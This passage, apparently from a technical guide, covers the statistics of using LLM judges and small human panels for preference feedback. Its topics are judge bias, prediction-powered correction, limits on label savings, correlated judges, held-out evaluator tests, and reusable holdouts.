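The judge copies the panel's departure from the target population, $b$, and adds its own, $j$. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) notes that AI judges tend to favour long or confident answers and their own output.

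The two errors can partly cancel. The editors' reward gap in favour of the curt letter was +1.0, and the public's was −0.5. If a bias toward length lowers the judge's reward for the curt letter by 0.8, the judge's gap is +0.2, and it picks that letter 55% of the time. This happens to be closer to the public's 38% than the editors' 73% is. If the company then revises the prompt until the judge matches the editors, the judge will pick the curt letter 73% of the time, and its labels will match the public's preferences less well.

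A judge can also exaggerate the panel's preferences. The editors choose the curt letter in 73% of comparisons, but a judge that has learned what they usually prefer may choose it in 95%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this raises the learned reward gap from 1.0 to 2.9, so training pushes the policy towards curt letters about three times as hard. Dubois and colleagues reported a related problem, that GPT-4's labels varied less than people's.

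The large number of labels makes these problems easy to miss. Treating 100,000 judge labels as independent gives a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, but collecting them does not reduce the 4.5-point error from hiring only five people in the length example.

A judge's consistency also does not show that its scores are right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models scored 300 responses three times each. They gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the responses, but their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human evaluators. Both models were far weaker than current judges, so these low correlations are weak evidence about the best judges today.

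### Correcting the judge's average

A company can measure an AI judge's average error on items that people have also labelled, then subtract it. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents it as a way to correct for a judge's bias instead of building a better judge.

Let $s$ be 1 if a person prefers the new version of the assistant and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde s$ be the judge's choice. If the judge labels $N$ items alone, and both the judge and a person label another $n$, the corrected estimate is

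$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(\tilde s_k - s_k\big).$$

Suppose the judge prefers the new version on 70% of 10,000 items. The company picks another 200 at random and shows each to a different person as well as the judge:

| | Person prefers new | Person prefers old |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers new | 110 | 32 |
| Judge prefers old | 10 | 48 |

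On these 200 items, the judge prefers the new version 71% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time. The judge's error is +11 points, so the corrected estimate is $70 - 11 = 59\%$.

Without the correction, the company would have reported 70%, give or take 0.9 points. The judge agreed with people on 79% of the items, which allows an average error of up to 21 points in either direction.

The correction has its own sampling error. By the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the standard error here is 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone. The company can do better by giving the corrected estimate a weight $\lambda$ and the plain human average a weight $1-\lambda$. The best weight is

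$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s)},$$

which is 0.59 in this example. The estimate becomes 59.4%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The judge's 10,200 labels have made 200 human labels as informative as 288. When a judge adds little, its weight falls towards zero. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to ranking several models.

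The method requires the human-labelled items to be a random sample of the items the judge labels. If people label only the easy pairs, the measured error will not apply to the hard ones. The company must also keep these items out of the data used to tune the judge. A judge tuned on the same 200 items might be off by only 2 points on them but by 11 points elsewhere, and the "corrected" estimate would be 68%.

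Subtracting 11 points also fixes only the average. It doesn't show which of the judge's labels are wrong, so a reward model trained on those labels is still trained on the errors. The correction is therefore mainly useful for comparing finished versions.

Arawjo tested corrected versions of nine standard statistical tests in simulations and recommends at least 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, an AI judge is worth using if the square of its correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, each human label is as informative as about 1.5 labels without the judge. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.31.

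High agreement did not remove the need for the correction. When Arawjo ran tests directly on judges' scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on many measures, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a test can detect a judge's small bias towards one system when the judge's scores have little random error, while more noise would hide that bias. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced false positives but never eliminated them.

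### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out the most that any such correction can gain. They consider yes-or-no scores and treat the judge as a black box. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, an unbiased correction can make each human label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

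labels, however many outputs the judge scores.

Their main theorem, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, assumes that the judge agrees with the true scores at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Under these assumptions, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

To see why, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdict is wrong on 10 of its answers. In the best case, the judge catches all ten of the model's mistakes but also rejects ten correct answers, so half its rejections are false. This gives $\rho^2 \approx 0.44$, so 56 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 100 human labels alone. In the worst case, the judge approves every answer. It still agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information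 about which answers are correct, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

For preference labels, the evaluated model's "success rate" is its win rate, which means the theorem's condition often fails. In the worked example, the judge agreed with people 79% of the time and the new assistant won only 60% of comparisons, so the theorem sets no limit.

Disagreement between people sets a limit instead. If two versions of the assistant are evenly matched and each item has one human label, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed the correlation between two evaluators' labels. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.45. Even a judge that predicted exactly how opinion divides on every item could make each contractor label count as only about 1.8 labels.

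Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings on real data, using multiple-choice exam questions and expert comparisons of chatbot answers. With judges from 2024, the savings were below a factor of two in every case but one, where leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2. On the exam questions, they were often well below two. Newer judges may do better on the same data, but they will also have to judge newer models.

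An AI judge can exceed this limit when a task is much easier to judge than to perform, as when the judge only has to check whether a letter contains the right date. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The theorem also applies to human judges. When crowdworkers are less accurate than the system they judge, their labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

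### Several judges

Using several AI judges seems like a way to recreate a panel, but they often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. The design effect formula gives an effective number of

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent judges. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these may be mistakes in the human labels, which would make every correct judge look wrong at once.

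In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt provided about as much information as 2.6 independent judges. Errors were more similar within a model family (a correlation of 0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a judge from another developer helps more than adding a new prompt. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not remove shared errors. If the company has tuned all the judges to match the same five editors, the judges also share those editors' house style.

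#### Combining their votes

A company with several AI judges must decide how to turn their votes into a prediction of what people prefer. It could average the votes, perhaps giving better judges more weight, or it could keep a table with a separate prediction for every pattern of votes. The table can capture cases where two judges are reliable only when they agree. But seven judges that each answer "A", "B" or "tie" can produce 2,187 patterns, and 50 human labels would leave nearly all of them without any data.

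*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu and Rao, June 2026) compared the two approaches using seven judges and four public datasets. RewardBench and LLMBar test whether a judge picks the better of two answers, SummEval contains human scores for summaries, and Arena100K contains people's choices between chatbot answers. Zhu and Rao fitted each method with 20 to 800 human labels.

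The simpler methods had lower error than the table in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and budget, and in 11 of those the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The table did slightly better in three of the four Arena100K comparisons, though none of those differences was clear. On artificial data in which the right answer depended on a combination of six judges' votes, the table had much lower error once it had enough labels.

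The procedure used more labels than the budgets include. The smallest LLMBar budget was 20 labels for fitting, but the researchers used another 100 to order the judges and 100 to choose among the fitted methods. When they allowed only 8 to 64 labels in total for fitting and selection, choosing a method from the data rarely beat a sensible default.

Arena100K is the dataset most like ordinary preference feedback, and every method did poorly on it. With 400 labels for fitting, the chosen simple method correctly predicted only 63% of people's choices. Using such predictions as training labels would add a lot of error.

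#### Rotating the judges

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, March 2026) argues for giving each item to one judge and rotating through the pool. With five judges, the first scores items 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second scores items 2, 7, 12 and so on. Each judge scores the same number of items, so differences in strictness cancel in the average, even though each item gets only one score.

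In one study, five judges scored three models' answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with ten conversations per question. A single judge's bias could differ by about 1.7 points between models, although leading models are often less than 0.5 points apart. The judge Qwen 2.5 7B ranked its own answers first, while the other judges ranked them last. When one randomly chosen judge scored the whole test, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's score. With five scores per question, rotating through the judges reduced the variance by 30–35% compared with choosing a judge at random each time.

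Rotation removes less bias than the paper's wording suggests, because Zhu and colleagues define each judge's bias relative to the average of all five. If the judges are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1.5 points more generous than the public, rotation cancels the differences between them but leaves their average error of 1 point. The company can estimate this error from human labels and subtract it as before.

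### Tuning the judge without overfitting it

Adjusting a judge to match a small calibration set is a form of training, so the judge can overfit. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using language models to grade open-ended answers. One used DSPy, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to reduce its error on a validation set. Expert grades were scarce, so the researchers validated on artificial examples. One model wrote answers meant to earn a given score, another checked the score, and an expert corrected any errors they noticed.

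The simplest method, a single prompt containing the scoring rubric, generally did best. On student essays, GPT-4o's average error was 12% of the scale with the plain rubric and 33% with the tuned prompt. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, tuning made almost no difference. Dev and colleagues suggest that the tuned prompts may have overfitted to the artificial examples, which probably did not resemble the real answers closely enough.

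Overfitting may not explain all of it. On a task about ordering DNA, four of the five models had exactly the same error after tuning, 18.8%. This suggests that they were giving identical scores, perhaps because of another fault in the prompts. Either way, a company should compare the tuned prompt with the plain one on human labels not used in the tuning. Arawjo reports that tools for building AI judges rarely keep the data used for tuning separate from the data used for testing.

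**The data split should separate evaluators as well as items.** Zhu and Rao kept both orderings of each comparison in the same part of the data but, like the InstructGPT researchers, did not separate the evaluators.

Suppose a company has 20 evaluators. It could tune the judge on labels from 12, choose between prompts using another four, and keep the last four for a final check, with different items for each group. If the judge matches 78% of the first group's labels on new items but only 70% of the last group's, it may have learned the first group's habits. The company should first check that people in the last group agree with one another as often as people in the first, since less consistent labels would also lower the match. Four people are too few for a precise estimate, so repeating the process with a different four left out each time would help.

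With only five editors, the company can tune the judge on four and test it on the fifth. This would show whether the judge had learned one editor's quirks, but not whether it had learned the newspaper's house style.

### When a judge helps a small panel

A judge reduces the error that comes from having too few items, not the error from having too few people. Suppose people in the worked example differ in how often they prefer the new version, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The company can divide the same 200 human labels among different numbers of people, drawn at random from the public:

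| People | Labels each | Standard error, human labels only (points) | Standard error with 10,200 judge labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

For a panel of five, the judge reduces the standard error by only 0.3 points. Dividing the same number of labels among ten people instead of five reduces it by 1 point without a judge. The judge is most useful when many people have each labelled a few items, because the remaining error then comes mostly from the small number of items.

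An AI judge can still be worth using with a small panel for questions with checkable answers. It can look for false dates, missing attachments or invented legal threats in 100,000 letters, and the editors can verify a random sample of its findings. For questions of taste, such as whether a letter sounds curt, the company should spend any additional money on adding another person to the panel.

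## Testing the result on people outside the panel

A company can find out whether an improvement carries over to other people by showing the new version to evaluators whose labels weren't used to build it. It should pick these evaluators at random from its list before training starts, because by the time the new version is ready, the easiest people to ask are the ones who trained it.

### Splitting people as well as prompts

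The company should divide its evaluators into three groups, as it would when tuning an AI judge. One group provides feedback for training, one guides choices along the way, such as when to stop, and one judges only the finished version. The second and third groups must be different people because picking the version a group likes best is a mild form of training on that group. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues chose among their supervised models using scores from a reward model trained on contractors' preferences, so the contractors' tastes influenced that choice as well. Even the third group becomes less independent if the company consults it in every round.

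The company should split its prompts too, so that it can test old and new people on both old and new prompts. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) divides its data into these four parts. Suppose the writing assistant's reward model predicts the following shares of choices correctly:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old evaluators | 88% | 74% |
| New evaluators | 72% | 70% |

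The model does best on old prompts judged by the old evaluators because it has memorised some of those labels. Memorisation can't help on new prompts, so the 4-point drop there from old evaluators to new ones comes from the change of people.

Both groups must judge the same pairs of drafts, or the drop could just mean that the new people got harder pairs. Existing datasets often make this impossible. In PRISM, people rated answers to prompts they had written themselves, so changing the people also changes the prompts. The reward-factorization researchers could not use PRISM in its original form for this reason.

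Members of one group may also agree with each other more often than members of the other, so the company should compare agreement within each group. InstructGPT's held-out contractors agreed with one another more often than its training contractors did, which raised the maximum possible accuracy at predicting one person's choice by about 3 points. A reward model could therefore score 3 points higher on the new people just because they agree more, and this would hide a real loss of the same size.

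The same four-way comparison works for the policy, using win rates instead of accuracy. For example, old evaluators might prefer the new assistant to the previous one on 70% of new prompts, while new evaluators prefer it on 60%. The reward gaps would then be 0.85 and 0.41, so about half of the gain would have carried over to the new evaluators.

This test is harder to run than the one for the reward model. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers can hold out part of an old dataset to test a reward model, but they can't go back and ask the people in it about newly generated answers. Researchers therefore often use AI judges at this stage, so they still don't know what new people would think of the answers.

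#### The interval around the result

Suppose ten new evaluators each label 200 pairs, and the reward model's accuracy on their choices averages 69%, with a standard deviation of 6 points between people. As with consistency rates, the interval has to allow for that variation, which widens it from 2 points either way to about 4.3.

On larger groups, the analyst can resample whole evaluators, as for an agreement statistic:

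1. Draw as many old evaluators as there were in the test, at random and with replacement, and keep all the labels of each person drawn.
2. Do the same for the new evaluators.
3. Recompute the difference in accuracy or win rate between the two groups.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

With only ten people in a group, the method makes the interval too narrow. In the example, it would give about 3.5 points either way instead of 4.3.

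### When models learned who wrote the data

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) gave an early demonstration that language models can learn to recognize who produced their training data. They trained BERT, a small language model of the time, to give the right answers on three datasets whose questions or sentences came from crowdworkers.

First they told the model who had written each example, and its accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the increase on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance. Then they trained it on examples from most of the writers and tested it on examples from groups of five others. The last column of the table compares the results with those from equally large test sets of randomly chosen examples.

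| Dataset | Writers | Examples | Accuracy without and with the writer's identity | Change on new writers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 52.2%, 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 53.6%, 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 380 | 402,517 | 82.9%, 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The model could also often identify the writers who contributed the most examples from the text alone. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model recognised that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8. F1 penalises both missed and false identifications, and a perfect score is 1. The scores for MNLI's top contributors were below 0.5.

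Geva and colleagues tested whether models did worse on new writers' questions only because those questions were harder. For one busy writer at a time, they moved 10% to 30% of the writer's questions from the test set into the training set. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would not happen if the questions were just hard. Accuracy barely changed in MNLI, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and its busiest writers supplied a smaller share of it.

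The largest drop, 23 points, is a rough figure because it comes from a group of writers who had produced only about 44 questions, and the results varied a lot between training runs. But accuracy fell for all five groups in OpenBookQA, which is fairly convincing evidence that the drop is real.

A follow-up suggests that accuracy does not always drop on new writers. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, collected 1,225 reading questions from 73 crowdworkers, asking each to write no more than 32. They trained models on questions from some of the writers and tested them on questions from the others. They also trained models on the same number of questions drawn from all the writers. Accuracy averaged 87.5% for both kinds of training over seven comparisons, so there was no average loss on new writers, although the paper describes the result as a replication of the 2019 finding.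 The limit on questions per person may have helped.

Accuracy fell to about 85% when the training questions came only from the writers who took the most shortcuts, such as copying phrases from the passage. Some of that drop may be due to the test questions, because the more careful writers wrote harder ones.

Evaluators who only choose between two drafts leave less identifying information in the data than people who write prompts. But a reward model may still identify some evaluators if they also write the prompts they judge. Contractors wrote about a fifth of the prompts in the training data for InstructGPT's reward model.

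### InstructGPT's two tests

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on a separate group of contractors who had produced none of the training data. Both groups compared the models' outputs with those of the same supervised model, and the new contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training contractors. The researchers concluded that the models were not "simply overfitting" to the people who trained them.

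This is good evidence against severe overfitting. But GPT-3 was easy to beat. In direct comparisons, the training contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to it 85% of the time, partly because GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all. Most people would notice that failure, whatever their taste in prose. To find out whether its latest round of feedback helped outsiders, a company needs to compare the new version with the one just before it.

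In the second test, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, then trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, holding out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the held-out group. (An appendix gives the two figures in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.) The gap is 2.8 points, give or take about 1 if the published margins of error are independent 95% intervals. Since guessing would be right 50% of the time, the reward models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing when tested on new contractors.

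Each of these reward models still learned from about 32 people, four fifths of a team of 40. If people's taste for length varies as in the earlier example, the average taste of 32 people is typically 1.8 points from the population's, while that of four people is typically 5 points from it. A company with five evaluators therefore can't use the small loss at InstructGPT to predict its own. To find out, it would have to train reward models that each leave out one of its five evaluators, and even then it would get only a rough answer.

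Both tests also drew on a narrow range of people. The new contractors came from the same two vendors as the old ones. They had not taken the screening test, which makes the first test a little more demanding, but they could still share those vendors' habits. In the second test, all the contractors had passed the same screening, read the same instructions and put their questions to the same researchers in a shared chat room. If this had led them all to prefer cautious answers, the reward models would have predicted the fifth group's cautious choices very well. Ouyang and colleagues called their experiment with new contractors preliminary and wanted tests on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

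### How many people the test needs

A test on a few outsiders can easily miss a gap as small as InstructGPT's. Suppose a reward model's accuracy varies from one evaluator to another with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% level, the company needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

evaluators in each group. For a gap of 2.8 points, that is about 72 old evaluators and 72 new ones. If the standard deviation were 3 points, 18 in each group would do, and if it were 10 points, the company would need 200.

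The formula assumes that each person labels so many pairs that the company knows their accuracy almost exactly. With fewer labels, chance adds to the differences between people. When accuracy is near 70%, a person who labels $m$ pairs adds $2{,}100/m$ to the variance of 36, in squared points:

| Labels per evaluator | Evaluators needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50 | 156 |
| 100 | 114 |
| 200 | 93 |
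| 500 | 80 |
| Unlimited | 72 |

With ten people in each group, a test would reliably detect only a gap of about 8 points or more. It would miss a true gap of 2.8 points about five times in six. A small company that finds "no significant difference" between its panel and outsiders has therefore learned very little, and it should report the confidence interval for the gap instead.

InstructGPT's five-fold test needed fewer people because the same contractors served as both old and new evaluators. A contractor who is hard to predict lowers accuracy in both roles, so most of the variation between contractors cancels when the two are compared. If each person's change in accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points, about a dozen people are enough to detect an average change of 2.8 points. The test requires training five reward models. Testing the policy in the same way would require training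 five policies too, and would still show nothing about people unlike those on the panel.

Serious panel overfitting takes far fewer people to detect. The five newspaper editors preferred the curt assistant 73% of the time, while the public preferred it 38% of the time. If individual rates vary by 10 points within each group and everyone judges 40 pairs, comparing four people from each group will usually reveal the difference. A company that can't afford 72 outsiders should still ask five people from outside the newsroom.

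### Results from 2025 and 2026

Direct tests of how much accuracy a reward model loses on new people are hard to find in recent work, although many researchers now use separate groups of people for training and testing. Most of these studies are about personalised reward models, which get some labels from each new person before the test. Bose and colleagues learn a small set of reward functions from the original users, then use a few of a new user's choices to find the mix that suits that person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits its users evenly between training and testing, and on its Reddit data the model learns from 50 comparisons by each new user.

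These studies measure how well a model adapts to someone new. This measure is useful for an assistant that adjusts to each user, but it can hide panel overfitting in one that treats everybody the same. Suppose a reward model strongly favors curt letters. After seeing 50 choices by Dana, the member of the public who joined the editors' panel, it might predict her other choices well, but the company's other customers would still get curt letters.

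*PEBS* (2026) gives a more direct figure. It trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons from 1,113 PRISM participants, and the model correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 other participants. Working out how much of the shortfall comes from testing on new people would require comparing this with the model's accuracy on new conversations from the original 1,113. That accuracy might be almost as low, because PRISM contains many close calls and personal questions.

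*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured how much training on a comparison helped reward models predict the user's choice. The researchers trained models on 25 random subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM and Community, and kept each user's comparisons together. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 of its dataset's models and absent for the other five. For most comparisons, training on them made little difference because the models usually predicted the choice correctly either way.

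People with at most a secondary education stood out in Community because the models did much worse on them when they were absent from training. They wrote about the same topics as everyone else and their English was no weaker, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less education. A company that recruits in waves should record who joined when, and test whether a model trained on one wave works for the next.

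The cause is less clear. Verhoeven and colleagues think the reward models memorised something particular to this group. Careless labels would produce the same pattern, because a model can memorise a random click but can't predict one from a new person. Having evaluators label some items twice would help distinguish these explanations. The drop also combines the effects of new users and new prompts, because every new user's prompts were also new to the model.

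### A check with 100 finance professionals

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) of Microsoft used a panel's feedback to refine chatbot answers, then tested the refined answers on other people. They asked 304 business professionals to compare three chatbots' answers to questions about companies, such as how a firm's profit margin had changed. A language model then rewrote the answers in two ways, one based on the professionals' written criticisms and the other only on their votes for the best answer. Answers rewritten to please a panel can overfit to it even when, as here, no new model is trained.

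Another 100 professionals then scored the panel's favourite original answer and its two rewrites from 1 to 10, without knowing which was which. The original averaged 6.87, the version based on criticisms 7.33 and the version based on votes 7.29. Both rewrites scored significantly higher than the original, with no clear difference between them.

All or nearly all of the 100 were probably new people. The paper calls them "additional" professionals and describes ten of them as new. But they came from the same recruitment platform, and the description of recruitment mentions no rule for excluding earlier participants. Even if all of them were new, they resembled the first panel in profession and willingness to do paid surveys.

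There was also no score from the old panel to compare with. Nearly all of the gain carried over to new people if the 304 professionals on that panel would have rated the rewrites half a point higher than the original, but only about half of it did if they would have rated them a full point higher.

#### What choosing easy questions does

Ling and colleagues tested only the 50 questions, out of 419, on which at least eight professionals had voted for the same answer. No question had more than ten evaluations, so at least 80% of evaluators had agreed on each of these 50. Suppose that 90% of professionals favour the same answer on half of all questions, and 60% do on the other half. With ten votes per question, 93% of the first half would pass this filter but only 17% of the second, so about 85% of the tested questions would be ones on which 90% of professionals agree.

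On such questions, a panel's preferences are most likely to match other people's, so panel overfitting is hardest to find there. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may not extend to questions on which experts disagree. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) does the opposite, keeping only comparisons on which five AI judges disagree strongly. That suits a study of personal taste, but it would probably make an ordinary reward model look worse than it is. A company that wants to know how its assistant performs in general should draw its test questions at random.

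Agreement about the original answers did not lead to agreement about the rewrites. More than 70% of the new professionals chose the same version as best on only 7 of the 50 questions. The version based on criticisms had the highest average score on 22 questions, the original on 18 and the version based on votes on 10. If all three had been equally good, each would have come first on about 17. The higher overall averages therefore seem to come from large improvements on some questions, while scores on many others changed little or fell.

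The researchers report that weak originals gained up to 4 points and that the strongest lost about 2. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact. Each original's average rests on only about ten scores, so an answer that happened to get harsh raters looks both weak and easy to improve. The study found a correlation of −0.90 between original score and gain. Even if the original and rewritten averages were unrelated, that correlation would be −0.71 if both had the same standard deviation, and −0.89 if the rewritten averages had half the standard deviation of the originals.

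The main significance test treats the 500 sets of scores as independent, although they came from 100 people who each judged five questions. If the gains in one person's scores correlate at 0.2 across questions, the design effect is 1.8 and the test statistic falls from 9.6 to about 5.3, still well above the 3.0 needed for significance. The average improvement on these 50 questions is therefore probably real.

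The improvement was also larger among the people the answers were meant for. The version based on criticisms scored 0.53 points higher than the original when evaluators said a question was relevant to their job, and 0.29 points higher when they said it wasn't.

Each participant in the check received \$15. Paying 100 members of the first panel the same amount to score the same answers would have cost another \$1,500 and shown whether the gain was much smaller among new people than among the panel.

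## Repeating the cycle with the same panel

After a new version does well with people outside the panel, the company will usually want to run another round, and the easiest people to ask are the evaluators who already know the job. Each further round with the same panel gives the company more chances to mistake the panel's tastes for quality.

### Picking the best of 20 versions

Suppose the company trains 20 versions of the writing assistant with slightly different settings. The public likes each version as much as the current assistant, so each would win 50% of comparisons with it. Five evaluators judge every version. A version's win rate with each evaluator varies around the public's 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, independently across evaluators and versions. The panel's average for a version then has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt5 \approx 4.5$ points.

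The company keeps the version with the highest average. To see how good it will look, let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. All $n$ draws fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^n$. Differentiating gives the density of $M_n$, and its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. For $n = 20$ this is 1.87, so the winner beats the average version by about $1.87 \times 4.5 \approx 8.4$ points. The panel prefers it to the current assistant 58% of the time, but a new panel would show no gain on average.

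| Versions compared | 5 evaluators (points) | 50 evaluators (points) | 200 evaluators (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

These figures assume that each person judges enough pairs that chance in individual choices hardly matters. If the five evaluators judge only 40 pairs each per version, the best of 20 versions looks about 10.6 points better than average, rather than 8.4. The inflation is smaller when the versions resemble one another, because a taste that favours all of them raises every score equally. If half the variance in an evaluator's tastes is shared across all 20 versions, the 8.4 points fall to 5.9.

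In practice, some versions really are better than others. Suppose their true win rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. With five evaluators, the winner looks about 10 points better than average, but only 3 of those points are real. With 50 evaluators, the winner looks 6 points better and 5 of those points are real, so the larger panel picks a better assistant even though the measured gain is smaller.

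Large companies have done this with public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt and vote between two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers privately tested many variants there and published only the best one's score. If 20 equally good variants each received 1,000 independent votes, the best one's win rate would be about 3 percentage points above average by chance.

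More votes would reduce that error but wouldn't remove the effect of tastes the voters share. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, not how well a model handles long, consequential work.

### Decisions that build on earlier ones

A company can account for testing 20 versions chosen in advance because it knows how many it tried. This is harder when each result influences what it tries next.

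Suppose the company instead tries 20 small changes in turn, such as a new greeting or a shorter closing line, and keeps each one that its five evaluators like better. The public is evenly divided on every change, and evaluators' tastes vary by 10 points per change. The company keeps about ten changes. If their effects on the reward add up, the panel prefers the final assistant to the original in about 76% of comparisons, while the public still prefers it in 50%. Choosing among 20 complete versions also used 20 panel results, but it inflated the win rate to only 58%. The step-by-step process inflates it more because it combines many small changes that the panel happened to like. With 50 evaluators, the panel would prefer the final assistant in about 59% of comparisons.

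The same problem arises whenever analysts reuse test data to guide their next choices, a practice statisticians call adaptive data analysis. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrate it in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. An analyst picks the attributes that correlate best with the label in the training data, keeps those that also correlate in the test data, and combines them into a classifier. With 500 attributes selected, the classifier scored over 63% on the test data, although no classifier could be expected to score above 50% on new data.

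#### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a way to use the same test data, or holdout, many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout. For each question about an average, such as a model's accuracy, it follows these steps:

1. Compute the average on the training data and on the holdout.
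2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

If the training panel prefers a new assistant 70% of the time and the holdout group prefers it 68% of the time, the company sees only the 70%. It learns that the result roughly holds, but no details of the holdout group's tastes that it could use in the next version. If the holdout group's figure is 58% instead, the company sees a figure close to 58% and uses up part of its budget.

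The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single data point can affect the answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of answers that use up budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

This theory fits human panels badly. It requires independent data points, and labels from the same person are not independent, so each data point has to be a person. With 20 questions, answers accurate to within 10 points, a budget of one and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the size of the holdout gives about 600 people, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a smaller group should be enough when people's rates vary by only 10 points. However, the guarantee does not cover a company with 20 holdout evaluators.

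The theory also assumes that the data stay fixed and that the analyst sees them only through the algorithm. But evaluators change between rounds, and a product manager who talks with holdout evaluators bypasses the algorithm. The method also cannot correct a biased sample, such as a holdout group drawn from a single newspaper.

#### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem, because contestants submit repeatedly and see a score each time. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show that a contestant can exploit this by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score above 50%, and taking a majority vote among them for every answer. With 4,000 test labels, 1,000 random submissions should produce an entry that scores about 61% despite having no real predictive ability.

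Their remedy releases a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise shows the old best again. In the version that sets its own margin, a submission has to beat the best one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test labels, the error of the simpler fixed-margin version grows no faster than $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, while exact scores can produce an error that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$.

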